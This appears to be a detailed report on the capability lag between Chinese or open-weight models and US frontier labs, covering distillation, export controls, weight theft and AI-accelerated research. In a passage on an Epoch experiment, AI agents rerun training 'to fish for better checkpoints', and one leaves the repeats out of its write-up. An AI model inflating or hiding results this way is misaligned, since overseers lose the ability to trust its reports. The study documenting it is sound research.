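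Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 465* (2026) that open models can look strong but sometimes lack closed models' ability to generalise. Although he has an obvious interest in this being true, there is some independent evidence for it. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

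Kimi K3 was further behind in hacking than its general scores would suggest. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of the same simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers also gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages. The best American models were able to run code of their own choosing through about 20 of them, and K3 through none.

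The size of the gap also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days before it published the weights, so Raschka's figure of 64 days would be 52 counted from the first sale.

Converting points into months can also mislead. Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch has found that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, so 8 points would take about seven months, but the average lag was only four months. The most likely explanation is that the frontier rose faster than usual in early 2026, or jumped shortly before some of the comparisons.

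All these lags measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, not how long the follower will need to reach today's best model. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. That date now looks too late. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out seven months after the announcement, scored higher on Raschka's index than Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rates almost level with Mythos Preview. But scaling01 used a different index, and Moonshot had deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro at hacking, the ability that made Mythos Preview alarming.

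### Whether the gap is closing

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a June analysis by Jamie Dborin of the company Doubleword, found that open-source models' average lag behind the frontier had stayed at just under five months across the 18 measures that Artificial Analysis made available (Dborin, 2026). The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other measures it had grown moderately. The date in the title comes from Artificial Analysis's main index alone, where the lag was shrinking and would reach zero that day if the trend continued.

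On December 3 itself, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind. Raschka used a different index, so this isn't a strict test of the forecast. But Kimi K3.1 Pro also trailed the leader on the main index, by 3 points, when it went on sale in October, and Anthropic has since released a stronger model.

*How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a forum post, redid the calculation on Epoch's index and did not find the same collapse in the lag. It suggests the collapse may be a statistical artefact. Scores on Artificial Analysis's index can't go above 100, which makes progress near the top look slow. scaling01 corrected for this and still found that the Chinese laboratories Moonshot and Z.ai had been improving faster on that index than American ones. One possible reason is that the index tests skills that are easy to see and train for.

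Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, also estimates that the gap is narrowing. In its fit, the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but a small error in either trend would change that date considerably.

The halving that Cloutier and colleagues found rests on only two halvings across three eras. It also concerns the first model of each era, which the leaders may have surpassed by the time an open model matches it. Their more useful finding may be that the gap moves in cycles. A leading laboratory jumps ahead with an advance, and then the others work out how it was done. The measured gap will therefore be larger just after a jump than just before the next one.

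Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a slight widening. AISI's estimate of the hacking lag fell from between six and ten months through most of 2025 to between four and seven. Tang Jie of Z.ai said earlier this year that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be "actually widening", though executives at Chinese labs who want more chips have a reason to say so. Together, the figures show that open models have nearly caught up on public coding tests, but not that the general lag is clearly shrinking. Three to six months is a fair summary of the general lag for late 2026, with hacking towards the upper end.

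### Models that outsiders can't test

All of these comparisons leave out models that laboratories have not released to the public. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the company announced it, though perhaps not to the same version. Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026) describes how Anthropic then shared it only with certain companies. The public got a model of about the same strength, Claude Fable 5, on June 9. So for about three and a half months, Anthropic was further ahead than a comparison of generally available models could show. If it had a similar head start in November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about five and a half months behind Anthropic's best model when it was released, rather than two.

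By August, Anthropic had an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model the same month because of the model's hacking ability (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). When OpenAI later announced a broad release, it limited the strongest hacking features to trusted testers at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones.

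These reports are hard to convert into a lead measured in months. Companies preparing to sell shares have a reason to let investors believe they are holding back better models. Chinese laboratories have unreleased models too, although scaling01 thinks American laboratories test theirs more thoroughly before release, which could add about a month to the true gap. But the direction of the error is fairly clear. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do, public scores make China look closer than it is. That could partly explain why Kimi K3 seemed to catch up so suddenly.

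### Copying published methods

The gap is surprisingly small given how much more the leaders spend on compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory, combined. The gap stays small partly because followers can learn the leader's methods without repeating its failed experiments, sometimes by working backwards from what a new model can do.

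Knowing that something is possible also helps followers catch up. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small team of academics nearly reproduced it within seven months from limited public information. When OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, some with several times less compute.

Copying still takes time. If a training run lasts three months, a follower that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would finish three months later. Moonshot avoided some of this delay with Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further instead of starting again. Followers also have to run their own experiments to find out what works, and Z.ai and MiniMax still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

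Epoch doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of the compute, partly because leaders copy followers too. DeepSeek's published methods are as useful to OpenAI as to Moonshot. Secrecy would slow the copying, but a lab can't sell a model without revealing what the model can do, and it can't stop all its researchers from changing jobs.

### Distillation

Epoch considers distillation the most convincing explanation for how laboratories with little compute keep up. Distillation takes little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of creating thousands of fake accounts to harvest its models' outputs. Google alleges that one actor prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times to copy it, Fast Company Middle East reports.

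The companies estimated the size of the campaigns themselves, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed laboratories gain from scrutiny of open ones. DeepSeek showed that the technique works by distilling R1 into versions of Alibaba's Qwen. R1 scored 79.8% on a test of competition mathematics and 71.5% on graduate-level science questions. After distillation, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and 62.1%. One with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9% and 33.8%, so distillation can't give a small model all of a large one's abilities.

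Epoch's weak guess is that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several times over, but not tenfold. If it cuts the requirement by a factor of four, a tenfold compute disadvantage shrinks to 2.5-fold. At the rate of progress Egan reported, the follower would then be about 11 months behind instead of 27. On these assumptions, distillation would account for more than half of the difference between a 27-month lag and the actual lag of Chinese laboratories, which is much shorter than 11 months.

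A laboratory has to develop the rest itself. Teaching a model to reason normally takes large-scale trial and error, so the laboratory must build its own training tasks and pay for the compute. Distilled models may also do better on the tests they were aimed at than on anything else. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness in hacking. American safeguards block much offensive hacking in the public versions of the models, so Moonshot may have had little to copy.

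A laboratory can protect a model completely from distillation by not letting outsiders use it, but then it earns nothing from the model. A laboratory that does let outsiders in can check who its customers are, close suspicious accounts and share what it learns with other laboratories. Anthropic also wants Congress to make clear that large-scale distillation by rivals is illegal, and a House committee has unanimously approved a bill on the subject. Detection will never be perfect, because one rival's few thousand accounts can look like a few thousand separate customers. But if distillation is worth as much as Epoch thinks, blocking even some of it would lengthen the lag.

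### Chips bought or rented abroad

Chinese laboratories also have more compute than export controls were supposed to allow. Federal prosecutors have charged a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. Anthropic lists this case among others and cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. They could do this without smuggling because US law controlled the sale of chips but not their use by someone in another country.

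Some Chinese companies may have bought the chips outright through foreign subsidiaries. This became possible after May 2025, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing a rule on worldwide access to AI chips (Quartz, 2026). A year later, the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026) told exporters that they still needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, including its foreign subsidiaries. But it did not require data centres to stop the work they were already doing. Quartz could not say how many chips Chinese companies had obtained this way.

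Meanwhile, the US government was loosening its export controls. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains that since January 15 it has reviewed applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Sellers must check their customers and guard against remote access. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close the rental loophole, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026).

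A rule that took effect on November 19 finally addressed renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The best evidence of what this might do comes from unnamed sources in the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost its access entirely.

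Less frequent releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were no further behind when it came out. If a laboratory releases a model every six months, and each is two months behind at release, its best model is between two and eight months behind, or five on average. With a year between releases, the range is two to fourteen months and the average is eight.

The rule has been in force for about two weeks, so nobody can measure its effect yet. All the Chinese models compared above came out before it. The rule doesn't affect chips already in China, and companies might get around it by renting smaller amounts from many providers. Stopping smuggling would take more inspectors and prosecutions. Licensed sales of H200s to China also replace some of the compute that the government's restrictions take away.

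### Theft

A finished model is a file, so anyone who copies it has the model itself rather than an imitation. In the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner warned that spending trillions on AI would be pointless if China could steal the weights or the main technical secrets. He wrote that the laboratories compared their security with that of "random tech startups". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) states that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has agents or access inside them.

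Even if this is right, China could have a spy in a laboratory without having its weights. The measured lags are some evidence that Chinese companies don't have them, or at least don't sell them. A company that released a stolen frontier model would match the leader on private tests as well as public ones, but DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 fell well short on CAISI's tests. The lags don't rule out theft by an intelligence service, which would have good reason to use a stolen model secretly, or theft of methods, which would be hard to distinguish from good research.

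Weights are easier to protect than ideas because they are so big. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. If a laboratory limited the data that could leave its servers unnoticed to one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 65 days to copy a model of that size, and the laboratory might have a newer one by then. A training method, however, can fit in a few pages of notes or in an engineer's memory. To protect it, a laboratory would have to vet its staff and limit what each of them knows, which would slow its own research. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted, no company is yet secure enough to stop a determined state.

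### What would settle it

Better data could answer much of this:

- CAISI or AISI could run the same private tests on every major model, American and Chinese, in the week it comes out. The tests would have to cover long tasks as well as short ones, and the testers would have to replace them before they became too easy.
- American laboratories could tell an outside auditor when their internal models first reached each score. The auditor could publish the average delay between that date and release without revealing anything about the models.
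- Chinese laboratories could disclose how much compute they used, where it was, and how much of their training data came from other companies' models. They are unlikely to volunteer this, but some of it may come out in court or in filings for share sales.

If Chinese laboratories have kept up mainly through rented chips and distillation, the new restrictions should leave the models they begin training in 2027 further behind, or cause them to release models less often. CAISI put the lag on private tests at eight months in April and six in June. If it instead keeps falling, to three or four months over several releases, then Chinese laboratories are closing the gap mainly through their own research, and tighter controls will do little to widen it.

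## Whether a lead grows once AI does AI research

A lag of three to six months matters more when AI is improving quickly. If the ability of the best models doubles every T months and the follower is L months behind, the leader's models are 2^(L/T) times as able as the follower's. With a four-month lag and a doubling every seven months, the leader's models are about 1.5 times as able. The same lag makes them 4 times as able if ability doubles every two months, and 16 times as able if it doubles every month.

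Followers may speed up too, because AI can help them copy. If the lag shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, L/T stays the same and so does the ratio. To keep the same ratio with a doubling every month, the follower would have to be only about 17 days behind. Part of the lag probably won't shrink so easily, because even if AI helps a follower work out how the leader made a new model and write code to imitate it, the follower still has to train its own model on the chips it has. The third column of the table assumes that only two of the four months shrink with the doubling time.

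| Ability doubles every | Lag stays at 4 months | Half of the lag shrinks | The whole lag shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 2.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 4.9 times | 1.5 times |

So a lead can grow even while the lag gets shorter, as long as the doubling time falls faster than the lag does.

The ratio is only useful if "twice as able" has a clear meaning. Index scores don't provide one, because a model that scores 60 isn't twice as good as one that scores 30. The length of tasks a model can complete is a better measure, but estimates of its doubling time differ. The Institute for Progress (IFP) puts it at roughly seven months. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives figures of about 30 seconds in 2022 and about 12 hours in 2026, which imply a doubling every four to five months.

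High test scores also don't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's general index. To find out whether a lead grows once AI does AI research, we would need to know how much faster one laboratory's models can improve their successors than another's can, given the same chips, and nobody publishes that information.

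### Why the gap might widen or close

Suppose each doubling of ability makes AI researchers work twice as fast, but the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work because they have already used the easiest ideas. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes 4 months, the next two take 3 and 2.25 months. A follower that stays four months behind on the same path would be one doubling behind when the leader finished its first, and about two and a half doublings behind a little over eight months later. The leader's models would have gone from twice as able as the follower's to more than five times as able, while the lag stayed at four months.

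But if each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, each takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows even though AI is doing the research. A shortage of chips for experiments also slows progress, because faster researchers still have to wait for results.

Secrecy helps the leader. A company that keeps its best model private loses sales, but if the model can do research, it makes up for some of that loss by helping to build the next one. Anthropic seems to think its methods are worth hiding. It let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

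Theft can shrink a lead, and a stolen model is more valuable if it can do research. Parrack warns that China could make up much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing weights or copying secret methods. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Christiano argues that laboratories should pause work on better algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion. A stolen model would soon be out of date, though, unless the thief had enough chips to continue the research. If the leader's models doubled in ability every month, one stolen two months ago would be only a quarter as able as the newest.

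A leader can also lose time through its own accidents. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Such delays matter more when progress is fast. With a doubling every month, a two-month stop would cut a four-month lead from 16-fold to 4-fold if the follower carried on.

### How much faster research has become

The leading laboratories say AI is already speeding up their work. Amodei dates a drastic acceleration to about the summer of 2026. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites figures from two companies. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most were using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and over $7,000 worth by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up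 from under 1% in February.

These figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster they make progress. A researcher can spend seven times as much on agents and get far less than seven times as much done. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares, and investors may pay more for a company whose product improves itself.

METR's study is better evidence, because METR is an outside organisation and looked at results. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on test scores (including those of unreleased models), training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

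METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published calculation uses Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speed-up at 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

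When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may be pulling away from its competitors, but METR offers two more mundane explanations for the difference. Anthropic's older models may have scored below their true ability, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence.

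Anthropic's public estimate of the speed-up from AI was firmer than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report the company wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. The difference matters because a doubling caused by AI is the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. METR reviewed the company's August risk assessment in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

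Leading companies differ in what they report. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Google says Gemini 4 Argon has not reached Google's thresholds for either automating or accelerating AI research.

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) works this out in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

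1. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training compute. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total. This range allows for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it AI caused.
2. Better methods in turn take both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the work with the same compute gives only the square root of 2 times as much progress. So researchers' work has to speed up by 4 to 9 times.
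3. Good ideas get harder to find, and faster research uses them up sooner. After several months at the new pace, the necessary speed-up might be about 10 times.

Cotra calls this very uncertain, but it is close to the roughly 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. An earlier staff survey gives some reason to discount that agreement. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

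Under the assumptions in Cotra's calculation, researchers who worked 100 times as fast with the same chips would find better methods only 10 times as fast, because limited compute would hold them back. A lead in AI researchers is therefore worth most to a laboratory with the chips to test their ideas.

### When an agent gets the whole project

AI does much worse when it has to run a research project by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new training technique. Epoch wanted to see whether they could match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. With SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent got 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one chip running for 3,000 hours, and no internet access.

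OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its technique made training much slower, and after adjusting for that, Epoch put the figure at 15%. The improvement also seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Anthropic's Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats. A laboratory that used such agents would need people to check all the agents' work, which would offset some of the time saved.

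In the same experiment, two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and Epoch also gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of them fully matched the original result. So a follower can't yet rely on an AI agent to reproduce a published method from the paper. Human engineers would still have to do some of the work, and the follower's lag may not shrink as fast as progress speeds up.

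Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked those papers' authors to grade the results as they would submissions to a leading conference. The agents ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and extra money for chips. They did all the engineering without help, but the authors scored the two results 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

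The agents began with ideas much like the authors' own, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and abandoned the most ambitious ideas within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. Both agents finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But the scores were so low that bias is unlikely to explain them.

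These failures are compatible with METR's finding. The models in these tests are older than the ones METR studied at Anthropic, and people there still choose most of the questions and decide which results to believe, while AI does much of the work in between. Suppose researchers used to spend 80% of their time on engineering and AI now does all of it in almost no time. They could work five times as fast even if AI never produced a good research idea. To get Cotra's tenfold speed-up this way, AI would have to do 90% of the work. The remaining 10% would limit any further gains until AI could do some of that as well.

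Patel doubts that AI needs much originality to transform AI research. AI recently solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours, even though there is little evidence that it can ask powerful new questions. Patel argues that AI is even better suited to AI research than to mathematics, because laboratories mainly want methods that work and don't need a new theory to explain them.

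Checking a proof takes little computing, while testing a training method may take thousands of chips, which weakens the comparison. And a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Still, most of what Patel describes is a search through combinations of known ideas, and a laboratory with plenty of chips could automate much of that search even if no agent passed the test Kirgis and colleagues set.

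### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

In November, Patel hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project about how likely AI research done by AI is to set off runaway progress (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). They disagreed most about a "software-only singularity", in which better AI uses a fixed supply of chips and real-world data so much more efficiently that, for example, ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he thinks the evidence is too weak to justify a higher estimate. His median date for full automation is 2040.

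Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that an explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. He thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. He expects that weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data will disappear soon after that. Kokotajlo thinks AI researchers will probably speed up faster than ideas get harder to find, while Erdil thinks they probably won't, at least not for long enough.

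Other forecasters disagree about how much AI will speed up progress. Patel changed his mind during the autumn and now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, sees a one-in-three chance that within a year AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government if nobody slows down. IFP cites a simple METR model in which AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The model predates the Anthropic study. IFP also points out that if the remaining problems are hard enough, full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress.

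Forecasters have recently underestimated the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This is a reason to take shorter forecasts seriously, but a doubling of the pace is still far from the 20-fold speed-up needed to make ten years of progress in six months.

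Even Erdil's lower estimate, a 10–20% chance that a four-month lead becomes overwhelming within three years, is large enough for a government to plan for, though it would also be a reason to negotiate before that happens. Erdil and Kokotajlo both think the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty on superintelligence.

### Has the lag widened?

On public measures, Chinese models haven't fallen further behind since the summer, as one might expect them to have done if AI were already widening the lead by doing AI research. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. Most other measurements either predate the summer or use different tests before and after it.

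The lag could shrink while the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays constant or grows. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, about twice Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag. If the doubling time also halved between the two releases, from seven months to three and a half, the best public model was about 1.5 times as capable as the follower's both times, and copying kept pace almost exactly. Using Kimi K3's lag instead gives 1.9, so whether the ratio grew depends on which Kimi release one picks.

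Whether the lead grows also depends on whether the public frontier has sped up. IFP reports that Epoch's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. If ability still doubles every seven months, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag means the leader's models are only about 1.2 times as able as it is, and the lead has shrunk.

Most of the acceleration may be in unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could be explained by Anthropic making one jump with Mythos and then continuing at its old pace, but that this explanation fails once unreleased models are included. If Kimi K3.1 Pro was really five and a half months behind, as Anthropic's earlier head start with Mythos suggests, a doubling time of three and a half months would make Anthropic's best model about 3 times as capable. Counting unreleased Chinese models would lower that figure.

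Public evidence doesn't show a growing lead, but there could be one inside the laboratories. Better tests of research ability would help, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Epoch AI has listed over sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Repeating those ratings would show whether AI is automating the choice of ideas as well as the engineering. Repeating Epoch's experiment with a paper too recent to be in the newest models' training data would test this more directly.

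Comparing the follower's lag with the doubling time over several releases, using private tests and including internal models, shows whether the lead is growing. If the doubling time falls to two months by late 2027 and copying keeps up, a follower that was four months behind when ability doubled every seven months should be only about five weeks behind. If it is still three or four months behind, the leader's advantage in ability has grown a great deal.

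A longer Chinese lag in 2027 would be harder to interpret, because the November rule on rented chips could cause it even if using AI for research had no effect. The gap between the leading American laboratories is a better test, since export controls don't stop any of them from buying chips. If one of them used AI to pull steadily ahead of competitors with as much compute, that would be strong evidence that a lead grows once AI does AI research. If the leader keeps changing while research gets faster, the other laboratories are probably still catching up through copying and independent discovery.

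## When many cheap attempts can replace one better model

Someone with a weaker model can sometimes make up for it by using the model more. For the price of one answer from a leading model, a company might get ten from a cheaper one and keep the best. This works if the cheaper model gets the job right at least sometimes and the company can easily tell which answers are right. It works less well if a person has to check every answer. The company may gain nothing against an opponent, because the opponent can buy cheap attempts too.

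### When a computer can check the answer

If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and a computer can recognise a success, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^N. When q is 1%, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of success. When q is 0.01%, the same chance takes 30,000 attempts, and when q is zero, the chance stays at zero however many attempts are made.

If each attempt succeeds with probability q, a success takes 1/q attempts on average, so its expected cost is the price of an attempt divided by q. A model at a tenth of the price therefore costs less per success if it succeeds more than a tenth as often. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare models from 2024 and early 2025. For adding two-digit numbers, a right answer from the small open model Llama-3.1-8B cost about 1/400 as much as one from OpenAI's o1. For competition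 mathematics, a solution cost more with the small model, averaging $15.33 compared with $2.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini. Both averages use the cost of a human expert wherever that was cheaper.

Claude Opus 4.6 rarely succeeded when Anthropic asked it to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts and got two successes, which worked only in its test environment. Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks when Anthropic repeated the experiment. At $2,000 per success, Opus 4.6 could have been a usable substitute for someone without access to Mythos, provided it kept succeeding at the same rate. But that rate might not have held, because both successes may have come from the easiest flaws.

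The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that q stays the same. This is roughly true for one model working on one problem. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) found that a small model's success rate on a given problem hardly changed from one session to the next. But q differs between problems, and people usually know only the average. If a model always solves half of its problems and never solves the rest, its average q is 50%, but extra attempts won't solve any more of them.

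Real models are partly like this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, studied a small Llama model that solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from adding a different model. Combining the Llama model with one of Google's Gemma models gained 1.6 percentage points, but would have gained 5 if their failures had been independent. Iyengar also looked at the results of 175 AI systems on 500 real software problems and found 26 that no system had solved, though some of those may have faulty tests that reject correct solutions.

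It is hard to know in advance whether q is tiny or zero. A hundred failures in a row are compatible with any q from zero to about 3%. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that, without further assumptions, a few attempts at each problem can't establish what many more would achieve, however many problems are tested. In *MATH-Beyond* (2025), which tested 21 models on hard mathematics problems, most of the gains came early, and progress had slowed considerably as the models approached 1,024 attempts.

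### Letting a model work for longer

Users can also let a model work longer on one attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* argues that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. About 8% of the short hacking tasks AISI uses took at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took 50 million.

More tokens don't always get a weaker model through a long task. On the simulated attack on a company network, the open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 of the 32 steps and then stalled, although AISI allowed each model 100 million tokens. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. The open models were much cheaper, though, for work they could already do reliably. On short tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. The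 difference between DeepSeek V4 Pro and the older Opus 4.5 was larger, at $0.28 against $12.50.

Long tasks favour better models because errors accumulate. If models can't correct their mistakes, one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 32-step task 72% of the time, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete it only 3% of the time. The weaker model would have to cost less than a twentieth as much per attempt to make up for the difference.

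MIRI, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimates in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that a developer that cuts its training compute to a tenth generally needs about 25 times as much inference compute to get the same result. The gains from inference eventually level off, and larger models get more out of each extra token on long, hard tasks.

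### When the checker makes mistakes

Many attempts are only useful if something can pick out the right one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) pointed out that software tests and AI judges, the usual checkers, sometimes pass wrong answers. Suppose a test passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If a cheap model is right 1% of the time, 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones will pass out of 10,000. An answer that passes has only a 17% chance of being right, and more attempts won't change that. For a better model that is right half the time, the chance is 95%.

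A better model can also make mistakes that are harder to catch. On one set of programming problems, Iyengar found that 1.5% of a weak model's wrong programs passed basic tests, compared with 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o.

Without a checker, users can take the model's most common answer across many attempts. Bay and Yearick analysed 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set of school mathematics problems. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters found the right answer to practically every problem at least once, but its most common answer was right for only 87% of them. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters was right 93% of the time on a single attempt. The small model could therefore have replaced the large one if a perfect checker had picked out its correct answers, but not if users took its most common answer.

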